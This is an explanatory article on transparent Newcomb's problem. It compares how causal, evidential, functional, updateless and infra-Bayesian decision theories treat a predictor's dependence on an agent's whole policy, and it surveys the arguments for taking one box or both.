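# Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the Difference Between Acausal and Pseudocausal Influence

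## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Transparent Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of rational choice. An agent can see what is in each of two boxes and may take both or only the second. A predictor has already either put a million dollars in the second box or left it empty, depending on what the agent would do on seeing it full. In the original Newcomb's problem, the second box stays closed until the agent has chosen.

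A choice can influence a predictor in two ways, and transparent Newcomb is a case where they differ. Influence is *pseudocausal* when the agent's plans matter only because its actions make some courses of events inconsistent. It is *acausal* when what happens may depend on everything the agent would do, including its responses to situations that never arise. The distinction comes from infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning and decision by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel.

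Robert Nozick published the original problem in 1969. He named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who first formulated it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*). Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only Box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, often called Omega, put the million in Box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only Box B. Omega has since left, so nothing the agent does now can change the contents. The agent knows all of this, as *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) states explicitly.

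Omega's accuracy varies between versions of the problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives Omega a record of 99% correct predictions. An agent who takes only Box B can then expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while an agent who takes both can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Yet whatever Box B holds, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than Box B alone. Decision theorists disagree about whether to choose by the expected payoffs, which favour taking one box, or by this comparison of contents, which favours taking both.

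The transparent version of Newcomb's problem does not need glass boxes, as long as the agent learns the result of the prediction before it acts. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a version of the original problem by the philosopher James Joyce, in which a rich psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill. On Friday he deposited a million dollars in your bank account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept it. Greene makes the problem transparent by having the psychologist tell you whether he made the deposit before you decide.

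### Which situation Omega consults

When the agent can see into Box B, we need to distinguish what it sees, what it does and what it would do. An *observation* is what the agent sees before acting, either a full Box B or an empty one. An *action* is what it then does, either taking only Box B or taking both boxes. A *history* is one complete sequence of observations and actions, and the game has four of them. If the agent sees that Box B is full, it gets $1,000,000 for taking only Box B and $1,001,000 for taking both boxes. If it sees that Box B is empty, it gets nothing for taking only Box B and $1,000 for taking both.

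A *policy* specifies an action for every sequence of observations the agent might make, including those it never makes. Here there are two possible observations and two actions, so there are four policies. Each policy is labeled with two numbers. The first is how many boxes the agent takes if it sees that Box B is full, and the second is how many it takes if it sees that Box B is empty. For example, an agent with policy 1/2 takes only Box B when it sees the million and both boxes when it does not.

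With a closed box there is a single possible observation, so a policy amounts to a single action, and "Omega predicts your choice" has one clear meaning. With an open box the phrase is incomplete, because the agent may respond to a full box in one way and to an empty box in another. Suppose Omega tried to fill Box B if and only if the agent will in fact end up taking only Box B. Write x for the state of Box B and π(x) for the number of boxes the agent takes on seeing that state. Omega then has to find an x such that

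x = full if and only if π(x) = 1.

For an agent with policy 1/1, the only solution is a full box, and for 2/2 it is an empty one. For 1/2, both states are solutions. The agent takes one box if Omega fills it and both if Omega leaves it empty, so Omega is right either way and the rule doesn't determine which it should do. For 2/1, there is no solution, because the agent takes both boxes if it sees a full one and only one if it sees an empty one, so Omega is always wrong. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, uses such an agent to show that no predictor could follow the unconditional rule for every possible agent. More computing power would not help Omega, because the rule itself has no solution for this agent.

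We can fix this by specifying what the agent sees in the situation Omega imagines. Under the *full-box rule*, Omega puts the million in the box if and only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Under the *empty-box rule*, Omega leaves the box empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. Omega's choice then depends on a single value, π(full) under the first rule and π(empty) under the second. If Omega never errs, the outcomes are as follows:

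| Policy (if full / if empty) | What happens under the full-box rule | Payoff | What happens under the empty-box rule | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | Box B full, agent takes one | $1,000,000 | Box B full, agent takes one | $1,000,000 |
| 1/2 | Box B full, agent takes one | $1,000,000 | Box B empty, agent takes both | $1,000 |
| 2/1 | Box B empty, agent takes one | $0 | Box B full, agent takes both | $1,001,000 |
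| 2/2 | Box B empty, agent takes both | $1,000 | Box B empty, agent takes both | $1,000 |

The two rules reward different policies. Under the full-box rule, an agent does best if it would leave the visible $1,000 behind when Box B is full; what it would do if Box B were empty does not affect its payoff. Under the empty-box rule, the best policy is 2/1, which is the worst of the four under the full-box rule. An agent with this policy takes both boxes when Box B is full, and Omega fills Box B because the agent would have taken only Box B had it been empty, leaving with nothing. Whether to take one box or two on seeing the million therefore depends on which rule Omega follows.

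Under both rules, an agent's payoff can depend on a response it never gets to make, though the rules differ in which agents this affects. Under the full-box rule, agents with policies 2/1 and 2/2 lose the million because of how they would respond to a full box, which they never see. Under the empty-box rule, agents with policies 1/1 and 2/1 gain the million because of how they would respond to an empty box, which they never see.

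The full-box rule is the usual one. Arbital, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) all use it to state the problem. "Transparent Newcomb" without qualification means this version.

Omega predicts what the agent would do on seeing a full Box B, so the agent's choice tests the prediction only if the box is full. An agent who would have taken only a full Box B, but who finds it empty and sensibly takes both boxes, looks like a two-boxer whom Omega predicted correctly, when in fact Omega made a mistake. In Arbital's description of Omega's record, everyone who has seen a full Box B has taken it alone, while some people who saw an empty one have been indignant about it. Arbital also gives Omega a small chance of error, which turns out to be important.

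### Origin, and Parfit's hitchhiker

The idea of revealing the contents is nearly as old as the philosophical literature on the problem. Greene traces it to a 1978 article by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which he cites from a 1981 reprint. In their variant, the agent takes the contents of the opaque box and learns what they are before deciding whether to take the thousand dollars in the other box as well. This order gives the agent the same knowledge at the moment of choice as two transparent boxes would.

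Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) makes the boxes themselves transparent and states the predictor's task in the conditional form that the full-box rule requires. The predictor works out what the agent would do if it saw the million, for example by simulating the agent in front of a full box, and need not forecast what the agent will actually do. Credit for the problem as people now discuss it is therefore best divided between Gibbard and Harper, who let the agent learn the contents before choosing, and Drescher, who made explicit which situation the predictor considers. Yudkowsky and Soares list Drescher among the forerunners of their own decision theory.

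The word "transparent" has a different meaning in some of these references. Greene points out that when John Broome, David Gauthier and Derek Parfit discuss transparency in this connection, they mean that other people can predict the agent. In their usage, the boxes may be opaque, as they are in Nozick's version.

Parfit uses the word in a story from *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that has the same form as transparent Newcomb. A man's car breaks down in the desert at night. He stops the only other driver in the area and promises her a large reward if she takes him home, where he keeps his money. He is unable to lie convincingly, so she can tell whether he would pay. Once he is home, paying can no longer help him. But if he would not pay at that point, she sees this in the desert and leaves him there. Later writers call the story *Parfit's hitchhiker* and often set the reward at $1,000.

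Being safe at home corresponds to seeing a full Box B, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 in Box A. The driver, like Omega under the full-box rule, acts on what the man would do in the good outcome, and she has already acted by the time he chooses. Arbital calls the two problems structurally similar and says that no known decision theory disputes this. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* says that the hitchhiker problem differs from ordinary Newcomb only in that the agent sees the result of the prediction before choosing. The hitchhiker problem differs slightly from the transparent boxes because a man left in the desert has no further decision to make, so nothing corresponds to the choice between one box and two when Box B is empty. His two policies, to pay or not to pay on arrival, match 1/2 and 2/2, because he keeps his money if she abandons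 him.

### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism starts from a problem with Bayesian learning. An ordinary Bayesian learner has a collection of hypotheses, each an exact probability distribution over histories, and it assigns them weights that it updates as it makes observations. Its predictions are guaranteed to converge on the truth if one of the hypotheses is exactly right. But as Kosoy explained in an interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, the real world is far more complex than any hypothesis an agent can work with, so there may be no exactly right hypothesis in the collection, and then the guarantee doesn't hold. Her solution is to make each hypothesis a *set* of distributions, which specifies some features of the world and leaves the rest open.

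Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits. An agent might believe that every second bit is zero and know nothing about the others. The matching hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which those bits are certainly zero, however the other bits behave, even if no computer could generate them. Averaging over the set would defeat its purpose, because the average is a single distribution that assigns definite odds to bits the agent knows nothing about. In the simplest form of the theory, the sets are convex, meaning they contain every mixture of their members. The full theory also needs more general objects, so that an agent who revises its beliefs after an observation will still want to follow the plan it made beforehand.

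An agent cannot hold an exact model of a predictor that models the agent. If it could, it could look up what Omega expects it to do and do the opposite. Kosoy therefore treats Newcomb's problem as a special case of the general difficulty that, when something in the world predicts the agent, the true description of that world is not among the agent's exact hypotheses.

A set of distributions does not by itself yield an expected payoff, so the theory needs a way to score policies. *Worst-case evaluation* gives a policy the lowest expected payoff among the possibilities that a hypothesis allows. For a hypothesis H and a policy π,

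score(π) = minimum, over all distributions P in H, of the expected payoff of π under P.

To describe the minimum, we can imagine an *adversary* who picks the worst distribution after seeing the policy.

Suppose the two open boxes are presented without Omega, and the agent believes that Box B is full with a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. Every policy does better with a full box than with an empty one, so its score, the lowest expected payoff over the interval, is the one at 0.3. Policy 2/2 scores 0.3 × $1,001,000 + 0.7 × $1,000 = $301,000. The same calculation gives $300,700 for 1/2, $300,300 for 2/1 and $300,000 for 1/1. If the true probability lies in the interval, policy 2/2 has an expected payoff of at least $301,000, and no other policy guarantees as much.

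An agent that attends to the worst case can still choose between policies, even though almost anything it does might end in disaster. It weights several hypotheses by probability, as a Bayesian does, and takes the minimum only within each. Suppose it gives 95% to the interval above and 5% to the hypothesis that all the money will prove worthless, whatever it does. The second hypothesis adds zero to every policy's score, so all four scores shrink by a twentieth and their order stays the same. A hypothesis affects the choice only if some policies do better under it than others.

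In this example 2/2 is rightly the best policy, because the interval from 0.3 to 0.45 is the same for all four policies. Such an interval describes a box that somebody filled without considering the agent. Omega does consider the agent, so a hypothesis about Omega must allow different possibilities for agents who act, or would act, differently.

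## Dependence on an action and dependence on a policy

Other people can respond to what an agent does on a given day, or to what they know it generally does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) illustrates the difference with self-driving cars. Suppose a car chooses at random each morning between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and driving carefully probably leads to better results. Now suppose cars that always drive carefully become common. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, so they cut in front of them. A car driving carefully acts the same way in both cases, but other drivers treat it differently in the second because they are responding to its policy.

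### Two kinds of environment

Write A for the set of actions, O for the set of observations and ΔO for the set of probability distributions over observations. An *environment* is a function

μ : (A × O)* × A → ΔO,

where (A × O)* is the set of all finite sequences of actions and observations. Given everything that has happened so far and the action the agent is now taking, μ gives the probability of each possible next observation. Nothing else about the agent enters into it.

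For problems with a predictor, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* (2025) uses a function of another type:

ν : Π × O^{<H} → ΔO.

Here Π is the set of policies, H is the number of rounds, and O^{<H} is the set of sequences of fewer than H observations. Actions no longer appear in the input because the policy and the observations so far determine them. But ν also receives the rest of the policy, including the agent's responses to observations it will never make. We call such a function a *policy-dependent environment*.

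Any environment can be turned into a policy-dependent one by looking up the agent's actions in its policy and ignoring the rest of the policy. A policy-dependent environment ν can be turned into an ordinary environment only if the rest of the policy makes no difference. If two policies have led to the same actions and observations so far and now choose the same action, an ordinary environment receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same probabilities for the next observation. If ν gives different probabilities for the two policies, no ordinary environment can reproduce it.

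### Why ordinary Newcomb reduces to an environment

In ordinary Newcomb, a policy amounts to a single action, so two agents who take the same action have the same policy and the check cannot fail. With an Omega that never errs, the environment is

μ(take one box) = $1,000,000 with certainty,
μ(take both boxes) = $1,000 with certainty,

where the observation is the amount of money received. Omega no longer appears in the description. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* notes this equivalence after working through the problem with an explicit predictor. Errors don't prevent the reduction either. If Omega is right 99% of the time, each action is followed by one of two amounts, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01.

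The reduction shows that an agent who chooses by the payoffs in μ needs nothing extra to handle ordinary Newcomb. It does not show that taking one box is rational, because an environment specifies what follows each action but not why. The same μ would describe a machine that fills Box B after the agent has chosen, and in that case nobody would recommend taking both boxes. Defenders of taking both will reply that Omega has already filled the box or left it empty, and that μ leaves out this crucial fact.

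It also assumes that the agent does not randomise in a way that Omega can take into account. Bell and colleagues point out that most versions of Newcomb's problem reduce to an ordinary decision process, in which outcomes depend only on the current situation and the action. They deliberately study a version that does not. In theirs, an agent takes one box with some probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The rewards, in arbitrary units, are 10 for a full opaque box and 5 for the transparent one. Taking one box then yields 10p on average and taking both yields 5 + 10p, so a policy that takes one box with probability p has an expected reward of

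p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to always take one box, for a reward of 10. But for every fixed p, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. This version fails the check above because an agent who always takes one box is certain to find the box full, while an agent who takes one box after tossing a coin to decide has only an even chance, even though both perform the same action.

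Bell and colleagues consider learning agents that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate, then every action it takes must be the best one given that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only policy that meets this condition is always taking both boxes, which earns a suboptimal reward of 5. Infra-Bayesianism works with deterministic policies, so ordinary Newcomb does reduce to an environment in that framework.

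### Why transparent Newcomb does not

With transparent boxes, the agent sees Box B before it chooses. To fit this into the format of ν, we can let the agent begin with an idle move that is the same under every policy, and then show it the box. All four policies have the same past just before the box is shown. But under the full-box rule, an Omega that never errs shows a full box to agents with policies 1/1 and 1/2 and an empty box to agents with policies 2/1 and 2/2, so the check fails at the first observation.

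We can also see the failure in the payoffs. An environment would have to show the agent a full box with some probability p, and p would have to be the same for every policy. The expected payoffs would be:

| Policy (if full / if empty) | Expected payoff in an environment | Actual payoff under the full-box rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | p × $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1/2 | p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
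| 2/1 | p × $1,001,000 | $0 |
| 2/2 | p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 | $1,000 |

The first row is correct only if p = 1, and the last only if p = 0. No policy does better than 2/2 in the environment, whatever p is. Under the full-box rule, however, 2/2 earns $1,000, while two other policies earn $1,000,000.

An environment can easily make an observation depend on an earlier action. Here the observation depends on a later action (for policy 1/2) or on an action that never happens (for policy 2/2).

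We could recover an environment by replacing the idle move with one that binds the agent to one of the four policies. Choosing a policy would then be an action, and the box's contents could depend on it. But this changes the problem, because transparent Newcomb is difficult when an agent looking at a million dollars can still take the other $1,000, and an agent bound in advance no longer has that choice.

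Two other well-known problems fail the same check. In *counterfactual mugging*, a predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 if and only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. When the coin lands tails, agents who would have paid and agents who would have refused have the same past but receive different amounts.

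In *XOR blackmail*, a house has a 1% chance of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner would pay. The blackmailer's letter claims that either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. The blackmailer sends it if and only if this claim is true. Owners who would pay therefore receive the letter when there are no termites (probability 99%), and owners who would refuse receive it when there are termites (probability 1%). Here again, what the owner first observes depends on a response that comes later or not at all.

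This check does not distinguish between transparent Newcomb, counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail. To separate them, we need a finer classification than the division into environments and non-environments.

### Three kinds of state

Infra-Bayesianism provides one based on what a complete state of the world contains. Its hypotheses about agents are *belief functions*, which assign to each policy a set of probability distributions over histories, or a set of somewhat more general objects. We can then ask how much information each state must contain for the states to generate a given belief function.

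| Label | What a state contains | How the agent makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | An environment that answers every possible action | Its actions are inputs to the environment |
| Pseudocausal | A single history, including the agent's own actions | Its actions make some histories inconsistent |
| Acausal | A policy together with a history that this policy could produce | Its whole policy determines which states are possible |

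A causal state specifies what happens for any action the agent takes. "Causal" here describes the form of the hypothesis, so it does not imply that taking one box puts money into Box B. The environment for the ordinary Newcomb's Problem is causal in this sense, even though Omega filled the box before the agent acted.

A pseudocausal state is more like a script that includes the agent's part. For ordinary Newcomb with a perfect Omega, there are two scripts. In one the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000, and in the other it takes both and gets $1,000. If the agent follows the script, the next observation in it occurs; otherwise, the state contradicts itself. In the theory, a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome, so the adversary has a reason to avoid scripts that the agent would break. An agent who takes one box would break the two-box script, which leaves the adversary with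 the script in which the agent gets $1,000,000.

An acausal state pairs a history with the agent's policy. Suppose Box B is empty and the agent takes both boxes. Policies 1/2 and 2/2 could both produce this history, since both take two boxes when Box B is empty. Under the full-box rule with a perfect Omega, however, it happens only to an agent with policy 2/2. Representing this difference requires the policy as well as the history.

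Ordinary probability theory gives no reason to compare environments with bare histories in this way. A single distribution over histories already includes the odds of what the agent will do, but an environment doesn't assign probabilities to histories until it is combined with a policy. The two become comparable if we represent an environment by the set of distributions that different policies would produce in it. The agent's actions then rule out some members of the set.

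Every causal belief function is also pseudocausal, and every belief function is acausal. Calling a problem acausal is therefore informative only if it means that the problem's states must include policies because histories alone would not be enough.

A 2021 summary of the then-new classification treated bare histories as ruling out acausal influence, and gave Newcomb's problem as an example of a case that requires a policy in the state. One of the theory's developers corrected both points. Pseudocausal influence is a real form of non-causal influence, but it works only through actions. The agent's current action may be correlated with past events or with what happens if a coin lands the other way, and the agent can exploit this by acting so that bad outcomes would be inconsistent. This is enough for counterfactual mugging and XOR blackmail. Transparent Newcomb, unlike ordinary Newcomb, requires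 acausal influence.

The difference depends on whether the agent can expose a wrong prediction. If the mugger wrongly expects an agent to refuse, the coin has an even chance of landing heads, in which case the agent pays and contradicts the prediction. In transparent Newcomb, the agent's choice tests Omega's prediction only if Box B is full, so an agent who finds it empty because of a wrong prediction cannot contradict that prediction.

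### Conditioning on an action or on a policy

A similar distinction appeared in earlier work that used single probability distributions. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an action by the expected payoff given that the agent takes it. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it would bring about, without treating it as evidence about anything it does not affect. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extended both theories to agents who act several times. In its model, a hidden state of the world influences both what the agent observes and what it does, so the agent's actions are evidence about that state.

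An evidential agent who plans several steps ahead can use this evidence in two ways. Write h for the history so far, a for the next action, e for the next observation and π for the agent's policy from now on. *Action-evidential* theory predicts the next observation with P(e | h, a). *Policy-evidential* theory uses P(e | h, π), so the agent also treats its planned responses to later situations as evidence. Causal decision theory does not split this way, because it replaces conditioning with an intervention, which sets the action from outside and so removes its dependence on the hidden state. Planned interventions then carry no evidence about that state, and Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same prediction as intervening on the next action alone.

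In the first example, a parasite makes people more inclined to pet cats. An agent has a 50% chance of being infected. It can pay a doctor to remove any infection, or it can stay away and perhaps meet a kitten. It loses 4 units if it sees the doctor and 10 if it is ill. The action-evidential agent values staying away at about −4.3, so it goes to the doctor. The policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten it meets and takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy. It therefore values staying away at about −3.5 and does not go.

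However, the numbers depend on a detail of the model. An infected agent who meets no kitten still makes a second move, which has no effect, and the calculation keeps only the half of those cases in which the move matches the policy. Without this idle move, the policy-evidential value of staying away would be about −5.1, and both agents would see the doctor. The idle move matters this much because Everitt and colleagues define conditioning on a policy as conditioning on the set of histories consistent with it.

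This definition limits what the theory can do in transparent Newcomb. Everitt and colleagues study a version called "Newcomb with Looking", in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Before any evidence, the box is equally likely to be full or empty. Whatever the agent sees, it takes one box with probability 99% if the box is full and both boxes with probability 99% if it is empty. For an agent who looks, the values are:

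| Policy after looking (if full / if empty) | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1 | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| 1/2 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 2/1 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 2/2 | $501,000 | $11,000 |

The action-evidential values are the same as in an environment with p = ½. Deciding to look gives the agent no evidence about the contents, so it expects to see a full box half the time, whatever it plans to do next. Causal decision theory gives the same four values.

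Policy-evidential theory does connect the box to the plan. Policy 1/1 fits 99% of the cases in which the box is full and 1% of those in which it is empty, so an agent with that policy expects a full box with probability 99%. But the theory assigns policy 1/2 about half the value of 1/1, although the two do equally well under the full-box rule. An agent with policy 1/2 takes one box if the box is full and both if it is empty. Under the model, each action is the likely one in its case, so the policy is no evidence about the contents. The predictor in this model matches the contents to the action the agent actually takes, which, as we saw earlier, leaves the box undetermined for policy 1/2.

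The difficulty remains if the predictor follows the full-box rule instead. The history in which the box is empty and the agent takes both is consistent with both 1/2 and 2/2, so an agent who conditions on 1/2 in this way cannot rule out that history. Despite its name, policy-evidential theory distinguishes policies only by the histories they could produce, as a pseudocausal hypothesis does.

Both evidential agents avoid looking. Everitt and colleagues require a plan that the agent will still want to follow later, and 1/1 fails this requirement. Once the agent has seen that the box is full, under both theories taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. The agent therefore leaves the box closed and takes only that box, for an expected $990,000. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent would ideally take one box and not care whether it had looked, but none of the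 three theories recommends this.

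## What the main decision theories advise when the box is seen to be full

Suppose the agent sees that Box B is full, and Omega follows the full-box rule and predicts correctly 99% of the time. The agent can take Box B alone for $1,000,000 or both boxes for $1,001,000. Causal and evidential decision theory both favour taking both boxes here, although they disagree when Box B is closed. Functional and updateless decision theory favour taking only Box B.

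### Agents who update on what they see

A causal agent first updates on its observation and becomes certain that Box B is full. It then compares the effects of its actions. Neither action can change the contents, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,001,000. The agent would also take both if Box B were empty, since $1,000 is better than nothing, which makes its policy 2/2. Omega foresees this, so the agent almost always finds Box B empty.

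In ordinary Newcomb, an evidential agent takes only the closed box because doing so is good evidence that the box is full. When the agent can see that the box is full, it already has better evidence than its own choice. According to Arbital, if the agent imagines learning that it took both boxes, it concludes that Omega has made its first mistake, not that it misperceived the contents of the box. It therefore assigns the two actions the same values as the causal agent does, and also takes both boxes.

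This reasoning requires that an agent could see a full box and take both. To value taking both, an evidential agent needs the probability of each outcome given what it has seen and done:

P(outcome | full, both) = P(outcome, full, both) / P(full, both).

If Omega sometimes errs, and the agent is not already certain that it will take one box, the denominator is positive and the value is $1,001,000, however rare the errors are. But if Omega never errs, nobody sees a full box and takes both, so the denominator is zero and the formula gives no value. This is why Arbital gives Omega a small chance of error.

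When Omega is a perfect predictor and the box is full, the advice of evidential theory depends on how we treat taking both boxes, which cannot happen. Yudkowsky and Soares define the theory with a convention that the agent ignores actions with probability zero. That leaves only one action, so the agent takes one box and keeps the million without comparing it with anything. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a review of their paper, objects to this treatment of improbable actions in general. He points out that many theorists deny that conditioning on an event of probability zero is always undefined, and he sees no reason to rank an undefined value below every number. If we allow such conditioning, the natural value of taking both boxes when the box is full is $1,001,000, and the evidential agent takes both.

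### Agents who choose a response

*Functional decision theory* evaluates the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure instead of its physical actions. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presented it in a philosophy journal. The theory relies on a relation called *subjunctive dependence*. Two calculators working on the same sum show the same answer, even if neither affects the other, because both answers depend on the same arithmetic. Similarly, the agent's choice and an accurate model of that choice both depend on the agent's decision procedure. When a functional agent imagines its procedure having a different output, it also imagines Omega making a different prediction.

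Such an agent does not respond to the full box by discarding the possibility that the box is empty. What it sees tells it which output it is choosing, namely its response to a full box. Let q be the probability that it would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. The two possible responses to a full box are then worth

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q,
both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q.

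In the first line, Omega usually fills the box, and the agent takes it. In the second, Omega usually leaves it empty, so what the agent gets depends on how it responds to an empty box. Taking one box is better by more than $979,000 whatever q is. This calculation is strange because the agent has a million dollars in front of it, yet when it imagines taking both boxes, it mostly imagines an empty Box B.

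*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, compares whole policies by their expected payoffs before any observation. With a 99% accurate Omega, the expected payoffs are $990,010 for policy 1/2, $990,000 for 1/1, $11,000 for 2/2 and $10,010 for 2/1. An updateless agent therefore follows 1/2 and takes one box when it sees the million. It still uses its observations, because under 1/2 it takes one box if the million is there and both if it is not. But when it scores a policy, it counts the situations that did not arise as well as the one that did. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes functional decision theory as a generalisation of Dai's theory, and the two agree in this problem.

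| Theory | Value of taking one box when it is full | Value of taking both | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both |
| Evidential, if Omega can err | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both |
| Evidential, if Omega never errs | $1,000,000 | Undefined | Depends on the convention |
| Functional and updateless (both boxes if empty) | $990,010 | $11,000 | One |

### The case for taking both boxes

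The agent can see the million and can do nothing to remove it, so from its position, leaving the $1,000 gains it nothing. A functional agent asks what the box would have contained if its theory had given different advice, and Schwarz considers this irrelevant to a person who can see what the box does contain. He makes the same point about blackmail. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know that nobody will ever blackmail you again. A functional agent refuses to pay, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz replies that avoiding the threat is no longer an option. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

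Schwarz also rejects the claim that agents who take one box simply do better. Among agents who see a full box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among agents who see an empty box. Agents who take one box do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent sees a full box. Schwarz agrees that counting this can make sense, for example when an engineer is deciding what kind of agent to build. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how its followers fare in a wide range of problems, however those problems came about.

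Another objection is that a functional agent has to imagine something impossible. What a decision procedure outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact, so imagining a different output means supposing a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so it would follow both that Box B is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions and regard this as a technical problem. The objection does not apply to comparing policies in transparent Newcomb, because a policy-dependent environment already covers all four policies, and we can compare them without supposing anything impossible. Schwarz suggests something similar when he asks why the agent shouldn't suppose that it is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice.

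In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill imagines that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and that Omega only checks where the agent is from. Omega might then predict fairly well without anything like a model of the agent's reasoning. A functional agent would probably treat the link between prediction and choice as a mere statistical correlation and take both boxes. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends the theory by assuming that the prediction does depend on the agent's decision procedure, which leads the agent to take one box. The full-box rule makes a similar assumption, since under it the contents depend on how this particular agent would respond to a full box. An Omega who only checked nationality would not be following that rule, even if its predictions were usually right.

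Schwarz's example *Procreation* also depends on the difference between this agent and others like it. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You believe your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, you might never have existed, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. The theory therefore advises you to have them. Your existence corresponds to the full box, and avoiding misery to the extra $1,000. But your father was not predicting your choice, so a causal agent with the same father would also exist and have a better life. The example is a serious problem for a theory that considers everyone who uses the same decision procedure, but it does not affect an agent who takes one box because Omega examined that agent's own policy.

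### The case for taking one box

An agent who would take both boxes on seeing them full finds Box B empty in 99 cases out of 100. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a theory of rational choice should not advise people to be the kind of agent who ends up poor when they could end up rich just by predictably taking one box.

They also doubt the intuition in favour of taking both boxes, because many people who share it think that Parfit's hitchhiker should pay the driver. The two problems have the same structure, so the difference may come from how we picture them. In one we imagine money left on a table, and in the other a man dying in the desert who then cheats the woman who saved him. At least one of the two intuitions is therefore unreliable, but it could be either. A causal decision theorist can conclude that paying the driver is honourable but leaves a purely selfish man worse off.

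Defenders of taking both boxes can appeal to *dominance*, the principle that you should not choose an option if another is better whatever the state of the world. If we hold the contents of Box B fixed, taking both is always better by $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison assumes causal decision theory's view of what to hold fixed. If we instead hold fixed the connection between the agent's procedure and Omega's prediction, taking both makes the agent poorer. Each theory has its own notion of dominance, so we cannot use the principle to choose between them.

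An evidential agent would rather not look into the box. If Omega predicted the agent's blindfolded choice, the agent would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, because it expects $990,000 if it doesn't look and $11,000 if it does. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that an agent could expect true and relevant information to harm it. An updateless agent doesn't expect this harm, because its policy already accounts for how Omega responds to what it would do with the information.

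### Acts, theories and kinds of agent

Evidential theorists have traditionally asked their causal opponents, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Greene argues that they can no longer use this argument once the boxes are transparent. Causal and evidential agents then both tend to end up poor, and followers of some third theory can ask both the same question. He concludes that the wealth of evidential agents in the original problem does not vindicate their theory, because their success does not generalise.

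Greene proposes treating decision theory as an experimental science, in which thought experiments measure what leads to success. An experimenter must choose which factor to vary. If we vary the *act* and control for everything it does not cause, we hold the contents of Box B fixed, and taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If we vary the agent's *decision theory*, we must start the experiment when the agent could first adopt a theory, which is before Omega's prediction. Agents who adopt a one-boxing theory then tend to earn the million. On this account, people who disagree about transparent Newcomb may be running different experiments, even if they agree about cause and effect and about expected utility.

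Greene prefers to vary the decision theory. Bad luck, false beliefs and limited abilities can keep people from their goals, but he finds it odd to count rationality as another obstacle. He calls a theory chosen for its results a *success-first* theory. He also rejects the reply that Omega rewards irrationality, because Omega rewards predicted one-boxing, whatever reasoning leads to it. He thinks those who judge acts by what they cause should accept that rational agents end up poorer here.

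Greene's causal version of the argument fails if Omega made its prediction before the agent was born, because the agent's adoption of a theory cannot then cause the box to be full. He says an experiment on this case would measure the success of whatever produces such agents, not the agents' rationality. Functional decision theory still applies because it relies on the prediction's dependence on the agent's decision procedure, not on the order of events.

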